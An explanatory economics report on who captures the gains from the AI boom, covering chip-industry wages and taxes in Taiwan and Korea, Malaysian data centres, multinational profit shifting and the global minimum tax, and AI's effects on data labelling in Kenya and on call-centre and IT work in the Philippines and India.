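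### How far the money reaches households

Taiwanese wages have risen much more slowly than output. In 2025, Taiwan's GDP grew by more than 7%, while average regular pay rose by about 3%, and consumer price inflation offset more than half of that rise. Household spending grew by less than 2% in real terms. Most of the additional output was exported or went into new factories and equipment.

Taiwan's median worker earned about NT$525,000 in 2023, while the average was around NT$700,000, because a relatively small number of very high salaries raise the average. TSMC's staff are among the high earners. For 2024 the company set aside NT$140.6 billion for bonuses and profit sharing, or roughly NT$2 million for each employee in Taiwan, almost four times the 2023 median. But TSMC has only about 84,000 employees worldwide, and the whole chip industry employs a few per cent of Taiwan's workforce. A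 waiter or a nurse gets a pay rise from the boom only if chip companies hire enough people to make workers scarce elsewhere, or if chip workers spend more at local businesses.

A stronger currency could spread the gains more widely by making imported food and fuel and foreign holidays cheaper for everyone, but the Taiwan dollar has weakened over the past year. 黃 reports that TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2% in US dollars, which means that a US dollar cost nearly 7% more in Taiwan dollars than a year earlier. The weaker currency raised TSMC's profits in Taiwan dollars and made imports more expensive for households when oil was already expensive.

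Many Taiwanese benefit as shareholders. Taiwan has more than 13 million brokerage accounts for about 23 million people, and TSMC's share price had risen by more than 64% in 2026 by early October, according to 권. Shareholders gained in proportion to what they owned, so an investor who started the year with NT$100,000 of TSMC shares gained more than NT$64,000, and one with a hundred times as many shares gained a hundred times that amount. People without savings gained nothing this way, and foreign investors own most of the company.

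Taxes pass some of the gains to people who own no shares. Taiwan's government collected more tax than it had budgeted for in several recent years, and from late 2025 it used some of its accumulated surplus to pay every resident NT$10,000 in cash. The payment was worth about 2% of a median worker's yearly pay, and proportionally more to a child or an unemployed person. It was made only once, while most of TSMC's profits recur as long as the boom lasts.

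In Korea, employees of SK hynix receive a much more direct share. Under a 2025 agreement with its unions, the company pays 10% of its yearly operating profit as bonuses, some of it over the following two years. At that rate, the third quarter of 2026 adds 8.3 trillion won to the bonuses. The company has around 35,000 employees, so each would receive an average of nearly 240 million won, or about $180,000, for those three months. These are large sums for factory technicians as well as engineers, but SK hynix employs only about one in 800 Korean workers. Its shareholders are due to receive far more than its employees, about 100 trillion won for 2026.

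Taxes could matter more to other Koreans. The top national corporate tax rate is 25%. If Samsung and SK hynix paid that rate on all their operating profit for the quarter, the government would collect almost 48 trillion won, or over 900,000 won for each resident. In all of 2024, all companies in Korea paid 62.5 trillion won in corporate tax.

The actual tax bill will be smaller than 48 trillion won, because both companies can deduct tax credits for investment and earn some of their profits abroad. SK hynix's profit after tax and other items was also only 39.8 trillion won, less than half of its operating profit, and taxes can explain only part of the difference. But even half of 48 trillion won would be a large sum that the government could spend on pensions or health care for people with no connection to the chip industry.

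### What a data centre leaves in the host country

Malaysia takes part in the AI boom through its chip industry and its data centres. It has packaged and tested chips since the 1970s, and its electronics industry employs hundreds of thousands of people. More recently, foreign technology companies have been building data centres there, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. 杨 reports that the IMF attributes some of Malaysia's unexpectedly strong growth to this construction.

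A new data centre adds less to GDP than the size of the investment suggests. Suppose a foreign company builds one in Malaysia, spending $1 billion on the building, power connections and cooling, and $3.5 billion on imported servers. The $3.5 billion counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the servers add nothing to Malaysia's GDP when they arrive. The $1 billion does add to GDP, except for the part spent on imported materials and equipment. Builders and electricians earn wages from the construction for a year or two and then have to find other work.

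Once the data centre is running, it might have yearly costs like these. The figures are invented but plausible for a site that uses 100 megawatts around the clock.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, replaced every five years | $700 million | Mostly Nvidia and the memory makers |
| Electricity at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour | $105 million | The local power company and its fuel suppliers |
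| 200 local staff at $25,000 each | $5 million | Local workers |

The electricity costs twenty times as much as the local staff. But Malaysia doesn't keep all of the $105 million, because it generates most of its power from coal and gas and imports much of the coal. If $50 million goes abroad for fuel, $55 million is left to pay for power stations, cables and the people who run them. The country gains from the sale only if the $55 million is more than the sale adds to these costs. If the power company has to build new plants and the data centre pays too little for its electricity to cover them, other customers or taxpayers make up the difference.

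Tax on profits could bring in much more than the wages. If the data centre makes a profit of $200 million a year and records it in Malaysia, the standard 24% corporate tax would raise $48 million. However, Malaysia has offered data centre investors generous tax allowances, which would reduce this amount. A full exemption in this example would cost the government almost ten times what the local staff earn. Governments offer such allowances because companies can choose between several countries with suitable land and electricity. Malaysia has some bargaining power because Singapore, where many of the customers are, is short of both.

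## Where the profits are recorded, taxed and owned

The foreign owner of a data centre in Malaysia pays Malaysian tax only on the profit it records there. A multinational can partly choose where it records profit, because its affiliates in different countries trade with each other, lend to each other and charge each other for patents, software and brands. Profit shifting means using these internal payments to move profit from high-tax to low-tax countries. The profit from a product can then appear in a country where it was not designed, made or sold.

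### How a royalty moves profit

An affiliate in a high-tax country can shift profit to a sister company in a lower-tax country by overpaying it for goods, paying it interest on loans, or paying it royalties for intellectual property. Royalties suit technology companies best, because these companies can transfer a patent or a program abroad by contract without moving the people who created it.

In a hypothetical example, a company writes a program in country A and sells it to customers in country B for $100 million a year. Its affiliate in B spends $20 million on sales and support. It also pays a royalty of $70 million to whichever part of the company owns the program, which leaves a profit of $10 million in B. Both countries tax profits at 25%.

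Before anyone knows whether the program will succeed, the company can sell it cheaply to an affiliate in country H, where the tax rate is 5%. The royalty then goes to H, although the programmers are still in A and the customers are still in B.

| Yearly tax, in $ million | Program owned in A | Program owned in H | Owned in H, which charges a 15% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
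| Country B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Country H | 0 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 13 |

Moving the program saves the company $14 million a year. Country A loses the revenue, while Country B, where the users live, collects only $2.5 million in every case.

The arm's-length principle in tax law is meant to prevent this by requiring affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. It works reasonably well for steel, which has a market price. But no outsider has ever bought the rights to this program, so there is no market price to compare against.

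Some governments tax profits from patents at a lower rate to encourage companies to bring their patents to the country. The average discount is 63%, according to Tax Justice Network's *Multinationals' IP tax break like 7-month tax break for workers*. The network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, estimates that these discounts cost the governments offering them at least $29 billion a year and other countries $84 billion. The $84 billion figure is less certain because it depends on how much profit companies move in response.

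### How much profit companies shift

Companies don't report how much profit they shift to tax havens, so *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates it by comparing foreign-owned and local firms in the same country. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms made about $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local firms made about 50 cents. In countries that are not tax havens, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. The paper assumes that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in a haven would have the same ratio of profits to wages as local firms, so it counts about $7.50 of every $8 they made in Ireland as shifted.

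Multinationals worldwide shifted $616 billion in profits, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. American multinationals shifted twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since a factory with expensive machines and few workers can have a high ratio for ordinary reasons. But Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in machinery, industry and research spending didn't explain the gap. They also checked their result against records of international payments. Unusually high royalties, interest and management fees paid to tax havens totaled $649 billion, close to the $616 billion of excess profit.

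*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates that companies shifted $1,038 billion of profits in 2023, or 34% of their foreign profits. The amount shifted was 69% higher than in 2015, but foreign profits had grown by 80%, so the share fell slightly. American companies account for all of the decline in the share since 2018. They shifted over half of their foreign profits that year and 41% in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27% to 31%. The United States had cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. These changes probably contributed to the decline, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

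Critics have argued that estimates of this kind count some profits twice. Suppose an Irish affiliate earns $100 million and pays it as a dividend to a Dutch holding company in the same group. If both report the $100 million as profit, the total is $200 million. The accounting researchers Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson pointed out this problem in American survey data on multinationals. It also affected the reports that large companies file with tax authorities on their profits in each country. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) corrects those reports for 2016 to 2019, the years before clearer OECD rules took effect.

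Gidron and colleagues reply that their method avoids double counting because it uses national accounts and statistics on foreign affiliates, which don't count such dividends as new profit. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show which countries lost the profit. They assign the loss to the country that paid the royalty or interest. In the invented example, they would count the $70 million as missing from B, although A would have taxed it if the program had stayed there. Their world total is therefore more reliable than their figures for each country's losses.

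Profit shifting can also reduce workers' pay. French law requires larger companies to share part of their profits with employees, and the less profit a company records in France, the less it has to share. *Shift or Share?* (Chiocchetti, Francois and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large French multinationals move €10.3 billion a year out of France, which lowers these payments and costs the government €3.7 billion in tax. It finds that the companies shift 19% of their foreign profits, well below Gidron and colleagues' 31% for all multinationals based outside the United States. French companies may shift less than others, but the difference also shows how much these estimates depend on the method.

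### Ireland's national accounts

Gidron and colleagues estimate that Ireland received $184 billion in shifted profit in 2023, more than any other country. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinationals had moved intellectual property there. Irish exports can include goods that never enter the country. If an Irish affiliate owns the rights to a device, pays a Chinese factory to make it and sells it in Germany, the sale counts as an Irish export.

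GNI subtracts the profits that belong to foreign owners, but in Ireland it still overstates residents' income. Suppose a foreign-owned affiliate earns €10 billion from a patent and deducts €6 billion in depreciation as the patent ages. Only the remaining €4 billion counts as profit owed to the foreign owners. Because GNI is measured before depreciation, the €6 billion stays in Irish GNI even though no Irish resident receives it.

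Ireland's statistics office therefore publishes modified gross national income, which removes this kind of depreciation on intellectual property and on leased aircraft. It also removes the profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but have few Irish shareholders. In 2024, Irish GDP was roughly €560 billion and modified gross national income about €320 billion, so judging Irish living standards by GDP would overestimate residents' income by about three-quarters.

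Ireland still gains a great deal from these companies. It collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, or over €5,000 per resident, not counting a one-off payment of back taxes by Apple. More than half of the €28 billion came from ten companies, so the government could face a large budget shortfall if one of them moved its patents.

### Tax competition between countries

A country that raises its corporate tax risks losing investment as well as recorded profit. "Intangible Yet Real", a chapter in the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, examines how one country's corporate taxes affect others. If a country raises its rate by one percentage point relative to rates elsewhere, foreign direct investment falls by a total of about 0.5% of GDP over three years, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. For an economy of $400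 billion, that would be about $2 billion. The loss of factories and offices would probably be smaller, because foreign direct investment also includes money that companies merely route through a country for tax reasons.

Tax cuts can harm other countries too. The IMF warns that a government that borrows to pay for them pushes up interest rates around the world, which discourages investment abroad. It also finds that stronger rules against tax avoidance protect revenue and support output.

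A box in the chapter, "The Geography of Innovation Income", covers patent transfers and royalty shares. Comparing the two is useful because royalties go to a patent's new owner even if the research stays where it is. In the invented example, H would gain a growing share of the world's royalties without employing any programmers.

### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed to tax the profits of large multinationals at 15% or more, and many began doing so in 2024. The rules cover groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Each group calculates its tax rate separately for every country where it operates. If the rate in a country is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax on its profit there, except for a portion exempted for its staff and equipment in that country.

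The country where the company records the profit can collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the right passes to the country where the group has its headquarters, and then to other countries where the group has employees and physical assets. The number of customers in a country doesn't affect its right to collect the tax.

In the invented example, the top-up is 10% of $70 million, or $7 million. H can collect all of it and end up with three times as much tax as before. The company still saves $7 million a year by keeping the program in H, so the tax halves the reward for profit shifting. Among real tax havens, Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial extra revenue from such top-ups, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, citing the *Financial Times*).

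The OECD (2026) estimates from a model that the minimum tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45% and raise the world's corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4% a year. Based on company accounts for 2024, the affected companies appear to have paid higher tax rates, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. One year of data is not enough to rule out a later fall, because companies plan factories and research years ahead.

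American companies are exempt from part of the system. The other G7 members accepted this in June 2025, and the wider group of signatories adopted it in 2026 as the Side-by-Side Package. Other countries no longer collect the top-up tax on profits that an American group records outside their borders. They can still charge it on profits recorded within their own borders, so Ireland or Bermuda can tax an American affiliate at 15%.

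The United States applies its own minimum tax of roughly 13 to 14% to American companies' foreign profits. It generally combines profits from different countries, so a company can offset income taxed at 5% in one country against income taxed at 25% in another. American companies therefore have more reason than their foreign competitors to use low-tax countries, at least where those countries charge no top-up tax of their own.

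Exempting American companies from the tax doesn't fully protect the United States from its effects. *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Dyrda, Hong and colleagues, 2026) finds in a model that American output still falls, because multinationals based elsewhere invest less in research and other intangible assets, which their American subsidiaries also use. The effects are small. Investment in intangible assets falls by 0.2 to 0.4% in the regions that adopt the tax.

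### Taxing companies where their users live

Country B collects no more under the minimum tax than it did before. Tax treaties usually stop a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has an office or staff there, and an AI company can serve a million users in that country without either.

A digital services tax gets around this by taxing revenue instead of profit. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020, mainly on online advertising, search engines, social media and marketplaces. A 3% tax on the program's $100 million of sales would bring B $3 million, more than it collects from the affiliate's profit, and the company couldn't avoid it by moving the program to H. But the company might raise its prices, and customers in B would then pay some of the tax. A company owes the tax even if it makes a loss. Many AI subscriptions would probably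 fall outside the existing taxes unless governments rewrote the tax rules.

The main obstacle is American opposition. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. A year later President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of any country with such a tax (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The threat came a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the EU refused to give way (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). If B exported $1 billion of goods to the United States, such a tariff could cost it far more than the $3 million it would gain from the tax.

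The OECD's alternative would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of any profit the largest companies made above 10% of revenue. If the program's owner were large enough to qualify and had no other costs, B could tax an extra $17.5 million of profit and collect about $4.4 million in tax. The plan never took effect, but countries have asked the OECD to work out how to continue, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

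Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations. Some want it to require countries to renegotiate their existing treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Renegotiation could let the countries where users live tax profits they can't tax today. The EU and Britain oppose the UN effort to end profit shifting, although they would be among its biggest winners, according to Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026). The network puts the worldwide gain at $394 billion.

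A tax on AI is at an earlier stage. At the IMF's October 2026 meetings, participants debated whether to tax chips, computing power or the use of AI services, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026). Such a tax might slow the replacement of workers, but it would delay the gains in productivity and wages. A tax on use raises money wherever there are users, while a tax on computing power mostly benefits countries with data centres.

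### Who owns the companies

Profit after tax belongs to the shareholders, who may live in yet another country. Nvidia's largest shareholders on paper are the American fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, each with around 8 or 9% in 2025. They hold the shares for millions of savers and pension funds, who receive the gains. Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang owned between 3 and 4%. Microsoft is similarly widely owned. Mark Zuckerberg had about 13% of the shares and around 60% of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook. Google's founders have a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

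Foreign investors own over 70% of TSMC, and a Taiwanese government fund owns about 6.4%. The fund's share of the company's NT$763 billion net profit for the third quarter of 2026 was about NT$49 billion, or roughly NT$2,100 per resident of Taiwan.

Foreigners own roughly a fifth of American corporate shares. Official figures can be as misleading about where these owners live as about where companies earn their profits. The largest recorded holders include the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Ireland, where many investment funds register on behalf of investors from other countries.

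A country without a leading AI company can still share in AI profits by owning shares in foreign ones. Norway's government, which invests the country's oil wealth abroad, owned about 1.3% of Nvidia in 2025. The same share of Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit of $77.5 billion is about $1 billion before tax, or $180 for each Norwegian. Few countries have savings like Norway's, and a country that starts buying shares now will pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect. It will do unusually well only if AI companies earn more than that.

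National accounts don't fully capture this income. If an American company keeps its profit instead of paying a dividend, a small foreign shareholder's portion of it counts towards American GNI. Norway's accounts show the gain as an increase in wealth when the share price rises.

Pension funds spread the gains more widely than direct shareholding, but not evenly. A worker whose pension comes from a personal investment account benefits when Nvidia's shares rise. A worker whose employer has promised a fixed pension receives the same amount, but the employer may be able to pay less into the fund.

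Share ownership in the United States is very concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

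### A model of income from foreign-owned AI

Growiec and colleagues also model how foreign ownership affects what a country earns from AI. They write the total disposable income of its residents as

Income = (1 − τK)(1 − ζK)rK + (1 − τH)wH + (1 − τAI)(1 − ζAI)pAI·AI + T

Here rK is the income from physical capital such as machines and computers, wH is wages for mental work, and pAI·AI is what AI services earn. The τ terms are tax rates, and T is money the government pays to residents. ζK and ζAI are the shares of the capital and AI used in the country that foreigners own. If foreigners own 90% of the AI, residents keep 10% of what it earns, before tax.

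Suppose a country produces 100 a year, made up of 60 in wages, 30 from capital and 10 from AI. Foreigners own 20% of the capital and 90% of the AI, and there are no taxes. Residents then receive 60 + 24 + 1 = 85. If AI raises output to 150, with 60 in wages, 45 from capital and 45 from AI, residents receive 60 + 36 + 4.5 = 100.5. They are better off, but more than two-thirds of the extra output goes abroad.

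A 20% tax on AI income would raise 9 if it also covered foreign owners. If the government paid this out to residents, and AI companies didn't raise their prices in response, residents' income would rise to about 109. Growiec and colleagues warn that without international cooperation, technology companies would probably use tax havens to avoid such taxes.

In this model, greater foreign ownership can make a country more equal because fewer residents receive large incomes from AI and capital. But the country as a whole is poorer, and none of its residents gain.

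Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of physical capital to matter more in the long run. If AI becomes able to do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto all the computers they have, so computers and robots become the scarce resource. Nearly all income then goes to their owners, and a tax on AI services raises little. This conclusion assumes that payments roughly match what each input contributes to production. If a few companies could keep AI prices high, the foreign-owned share of the software would remain important for much longer.

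The model is purely theoretical and does not estimate the foreign-owned share for any country. It also leaves out what residents earn from capital and AI they own abroad, so it would count the American AI that Norwegians use but not the Nvidia shares that Norway owns.

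## Offshored office work and data labelling when AI can do part of it

A country that owns no AI companies can still earn money from AI by selling labour to the companies that build or use it. When a company moves office work abroad, it saves the difference between what the work would have cost at home and what it pays the foreign contractor. The contractor keeps what remains of that payment after covering staff, premises and taxes. The contractor's workers gain whatever the job offers beyond the next best job they could get.

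Unlike an iPhone factory, a call centre buys few parts from abroad, so most of the price it charges is value added in the country where the work happens. How much of that value the country keeps depends mainly on wages and on who owns the contractor.

### A labelling contract in Kenya

AI companies pay people to label data, which means marking examples so that a model can learn from them. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes one such project, drawing on internal documents, payslips and interviews. From November 2021, OpenAI sent passages about violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen people labelled them, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT.

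OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior staff who checked their work took home up to $2. A nine-hour shift cost OpenAI $112.50, of which a junior labeller received about $12.

Sama's profit was much less than the other $100. The company told Perrigo that the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, but it didn't say how much was left. If those other costs came to $6 an hour, Sama kept about $5 of the $12.50, and if they came to $10, about $1. The profit belonged to the owners of an American company, so Kenya's national income from the contract was mostly wages, taxes and local purchases.

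OpenAI's saving depends on what the work would have cost elsewhere. If an American contractor would have charged $30 an hour, OpenAI saved $17.50 an hour, more than ten times what a junior labeller took home. The whole project cost OpenAI about $150,000, and a year later the company was discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors. The labellers' contribution to ChatGPT had little influence on their pay because, like the companies that assembled the iPod, they were easy to replace.

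The workers' gains are less clear. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, so a labeller who could have had that job may have gained nothing. The comparison is rough because the labellers' figures are after tax. But many people in Nairobi can't get a job that pays the legal minimum. When Sama ended the project early, in 2022, one employee objected that the work had been a way to provide for their families, which suggests that the alternatives were worse.

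The labellers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit material. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. At least part of the $70 was therefore compensation for harm, and it may not have been enough.

Most of the workers moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would also stop moderating content for Facebook, work that about 200 people in Nairobi did under a $3.9 million contract. Perrigo's earlier reporting on those moderators led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

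Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* describes a later investigation by the American television programme 60 Minutes, which again put the workers' pay at about $2 an hour. The article presents the $12.50 as pay the workers should have received, but in the contracts it was the price of Sama's whole service.

AI companies have since started buying harder labelling. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples for AI models, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Many of these experts live in rich countries. As models learn to do the simpler labelling themselves, more of the money may go to people with professional qualifications and less to labellers in places like Nairobi.

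### How AI changes the split

Suppose a contractor in Manila charges an American client $12 an hour for each call centre worker, and each worker resolves six calls an hour. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant at a large call centre raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by 15%. With the same improvement, each worker in Manila would resolve 6.9 calls an hour.

A client that pays by the hour needs 13% fewer hours and gets the saving at once. If the client pays $2 for each resolved call, the contractor earns $13.80 an hour instead of $12 and keeps the difference, minus the cost of the AI, until a competitor offers a lower price. The workers get a share only if the contractor would struggle to replace them, and an assistant that helps beginners most, as this one did, makes experienced staff easier to replace.

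The contractor also needs 15% more calls to keep everyone employed. Lower prices may attract companies that could not previously afford telephone support, but demand may grow only slightly.

AI can also lead companies to move offshored work back to their home country. Suppose the client receives 1,000 calls a day, which cost $6 each to answer in the United States and $2 each in Manila. If it offshores the calls, the client also spends $1,000 a day on managing the foreign contract, training staff and protecting customers' data. Offshoring then costs $3,000 a day in total, which is $3,000 less than the $6,000 it would cost to answer the calls in the United States.

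Now an AI system answers 800 of the calls for 20 cents each. Answering the other 200 in Manila would cost $1,400, made up of $400 for the calls and $1,000 for managing the contract. Answering them in the United States would cost $1,200, so the client ends the contract, although wages in Manila are still a third of those in the United States. If the management cost fell to $500 as the contract shrank, the 200 difficult calls would stay in Manila.

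### Korinek and Stiglitz's argument

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could make entire countries poorer if cheap labour is their main export. In their model, a developing country has workers but no capital. It sells the products of their labour to rich countries, which combine them with capital to make everything that people consume. World output is

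Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Each worker earns (1−α)Y/L. This wage is also the developing country's terms of trade, because the country exports only labour-intensive products and pays for its imports with them. Labour-saving AI raises α, since capital takes over some of the work.

The next table uses invented numbers. The world has 200 units of capital and 100 workers, 25 of them in the developing country, and AI raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

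| Income | Before AI | After AI | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing country | 19.8 | 17.7 | 23.7 |
| Workers in rich countries | 59.4 | 53.0 | 71.0 |
| Owners of capital | 52.8 | 70.7 | 94.7 |
| World | 132.0 | 141.4 | 189.5 |

World output rises by 7% at first, but wages fall by 11% everywhere. In the rich countries, owners of capital gain almost three times as much as workers lose, so governments there could tax the owners and compensate the workers. But the developing country has no winners to tax, and Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no global government exists to move money from winners in one country to losers in another.

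In this result, AI raises wages by making the world more productive but lowers them by reducing labour's share of income. For a small rise in α, wages fall if capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4. Above that level, labour is so scarce that the productivity gain outweighs the smaller share. Nobody can check real economies against this threshold, because it depends on the units in which the model measures capital.

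The loss may also be temporary. AI makes capital more profitable, so its owners invest more, and the additional capital raises wages. The last column of the table assumes that they keep investing until the return on capital falls back to its original level, which leaves wages 20% higher than before AI. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers must gain in the long run in this simple version of the model.

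In the example, however, the world's capital has to grow by 80% first, which could take decades. Workers can also lose permanently if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land or highly skilled staff, because whoever supplies it may receive all the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it possible, perhaps likely, that AI will hurt workers, but also describe technologies that help people instead of replacing them.

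A good reply to their argument is that AI also makes labour easier to sell abroad. The model treats an hour of work in the developing country as equal to an hour in a rich one, but real clients pay less for work that involves misunderstandings and language problems. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that better translation may now be making labour easier to trade, as it once did with goods. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings increased exports by 17.5%.

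Suppose language problems make an hour of offshore work worth only 60% as much to a client as an hour of work in the client's own country, and AI raises this to 80%. Offshore workers can then earn a third more relative to workers in the client's country, which more than makes up for the 11% fall in the example. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's terms, AI has made the tasks easier to offshore.

The eBay result is weaker evidence for services than for goods. People still have to make the goods in a translated listing, but software that can translate for a Filipino employee may also be able to answer the customer. Translation also helps new competitors of the Philippines and India, which have attracted call centres partly because so many people there speak English. That advantage will matter less if translation software lets workers in Viet Nam serve American customers just as well.

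### Call centres and IT companies so far

Call centre employment is falling worldwide. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the most recent was the largest.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in line with other office work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general economic slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Other changes in customer service could also be responsible, such as websites that let people solve simple problems themselves.

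In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of call centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where their median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures don't cover people who stopped working.

Operators expect further savings. The multinational TP aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another large operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. If their clients are in rich countries and prices fall with costs, most of the savings will go to those countries rather than to the countries where the staff work.

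Philippine contact centres and related business services employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 60,000 more than a year earlier, according to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). The figures come from the industry's association, which credits AI with part of the growth and expects 1.73 million workers in 2026.

The economist J.C. Punongbayan warns in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that such totals don't isolate the effect of AI, since the industry might have hired more people without it. He adds that American proposals to discourage offshoring could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines, regardless of what AI can do.

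The wider Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes IT services, employed about 1.9 million people and had revenue of $40 billion in 2025. It once aimed to employ 2.5 million by 2028. It now forecasts 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and revenue of $43.3 to 50.5 billion, according to Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*. Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025, so the lower target is not clear evidence of damage from AI.

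In the low forecast, the industry earns 8% more revenue than in 2025 with slightly fewer workers. The industry describes this as a move towards more valuable services. But revenue per worker would rise by only about 11% over three years in the low forecast and 12% in the high one, or less than 4% a year before inflation. That would leave little room for real pay rises unless contractors accepted lower margins.

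India's large IT companies sell programming as well as customer support, and their results in 2025 were mixed. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, had about 593,000 employees in September, 3% fewer than a year earlier. In July it announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, which its chief executive blamed on mismatched skills rather than AI. Its revenue also fell by about 3% after adjusting for exchange rates, partly because a large contract with an Indian telephone company was ending. Infosys, a competitor, increased its revenue by about 3% and added about 8,000 employees in a single quarter.

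IT companies keep most of their prices secret, but clients have been asking for discounts when they renew contracts, because AI lets suppliers do the same work with fewer people. TCS still had an operating margin of about 25%, compared with 3% for an electronics assembler such as Foxconn, so it had room to cut prices.

Its revenue per employee had hardly changed. If AI lets each programmer do more work and the price of that work falls in proportion, revenue per employee stays the same and clients get the whole gain. But revenue per employee would also stay the same if AI had made little difference, so we can't tell from these figures which happened.

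### Why the indicators can disagree

Call centre employment can fall worldwide while rising in the Philippines. Suppose there are 1,000 call centre jobs, half in rich countries and half in the Philippines. If AI eliminates 50 jobs in each place, and companies move another 70 from rich countries to the Philippines to save money, the worldwide total falls to 900 while the number in the Philippines rises from 500 to 520.

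| Jobs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 500 | 380 | −24% |
| Philippines | 500 | 520 | +4% |
| World | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |

Philippine employment grows by 4%, although AI has eliminated a tenth of the jobs there. The growth would end once companies had no more work to move.

The real figures also count different things. Revelio Labs tracks call centre workers largely through online professional profiles, which some people never create or update. The Philippine association's total includes other business services, such as processing invoices. It also covers 2025, while Revelio Labs' latest figures are from 2026. In India, some clients have replaced contractors with their own offices, so jobs can leave TCS but stay in the country.

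Employment may also react late. Call centres have high staff turnover, so a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 30 of 100 employees leave each year and the company replaces only 25, employment falls by 5% but openings for newcomers fall by 17%. The loss then falls mainly on young people who would have been hired. According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs, entry-level office jobs in poorer countries have been a route into secure work, particularly for women and young people.

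These counts don't measure who receives the gains. An industry could employ more people while clients took all the savings from AI, or employ fewer people and pay them better.

### Income from workers abroad

Countries also sell labour when their people work abroad and send money home. These remittances can link a country to AI even if few people there use it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates the AI exposure of 141 countries, which is roughly the share of working time that AI could save. Each country's figure is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people do each job. Exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has many banks.

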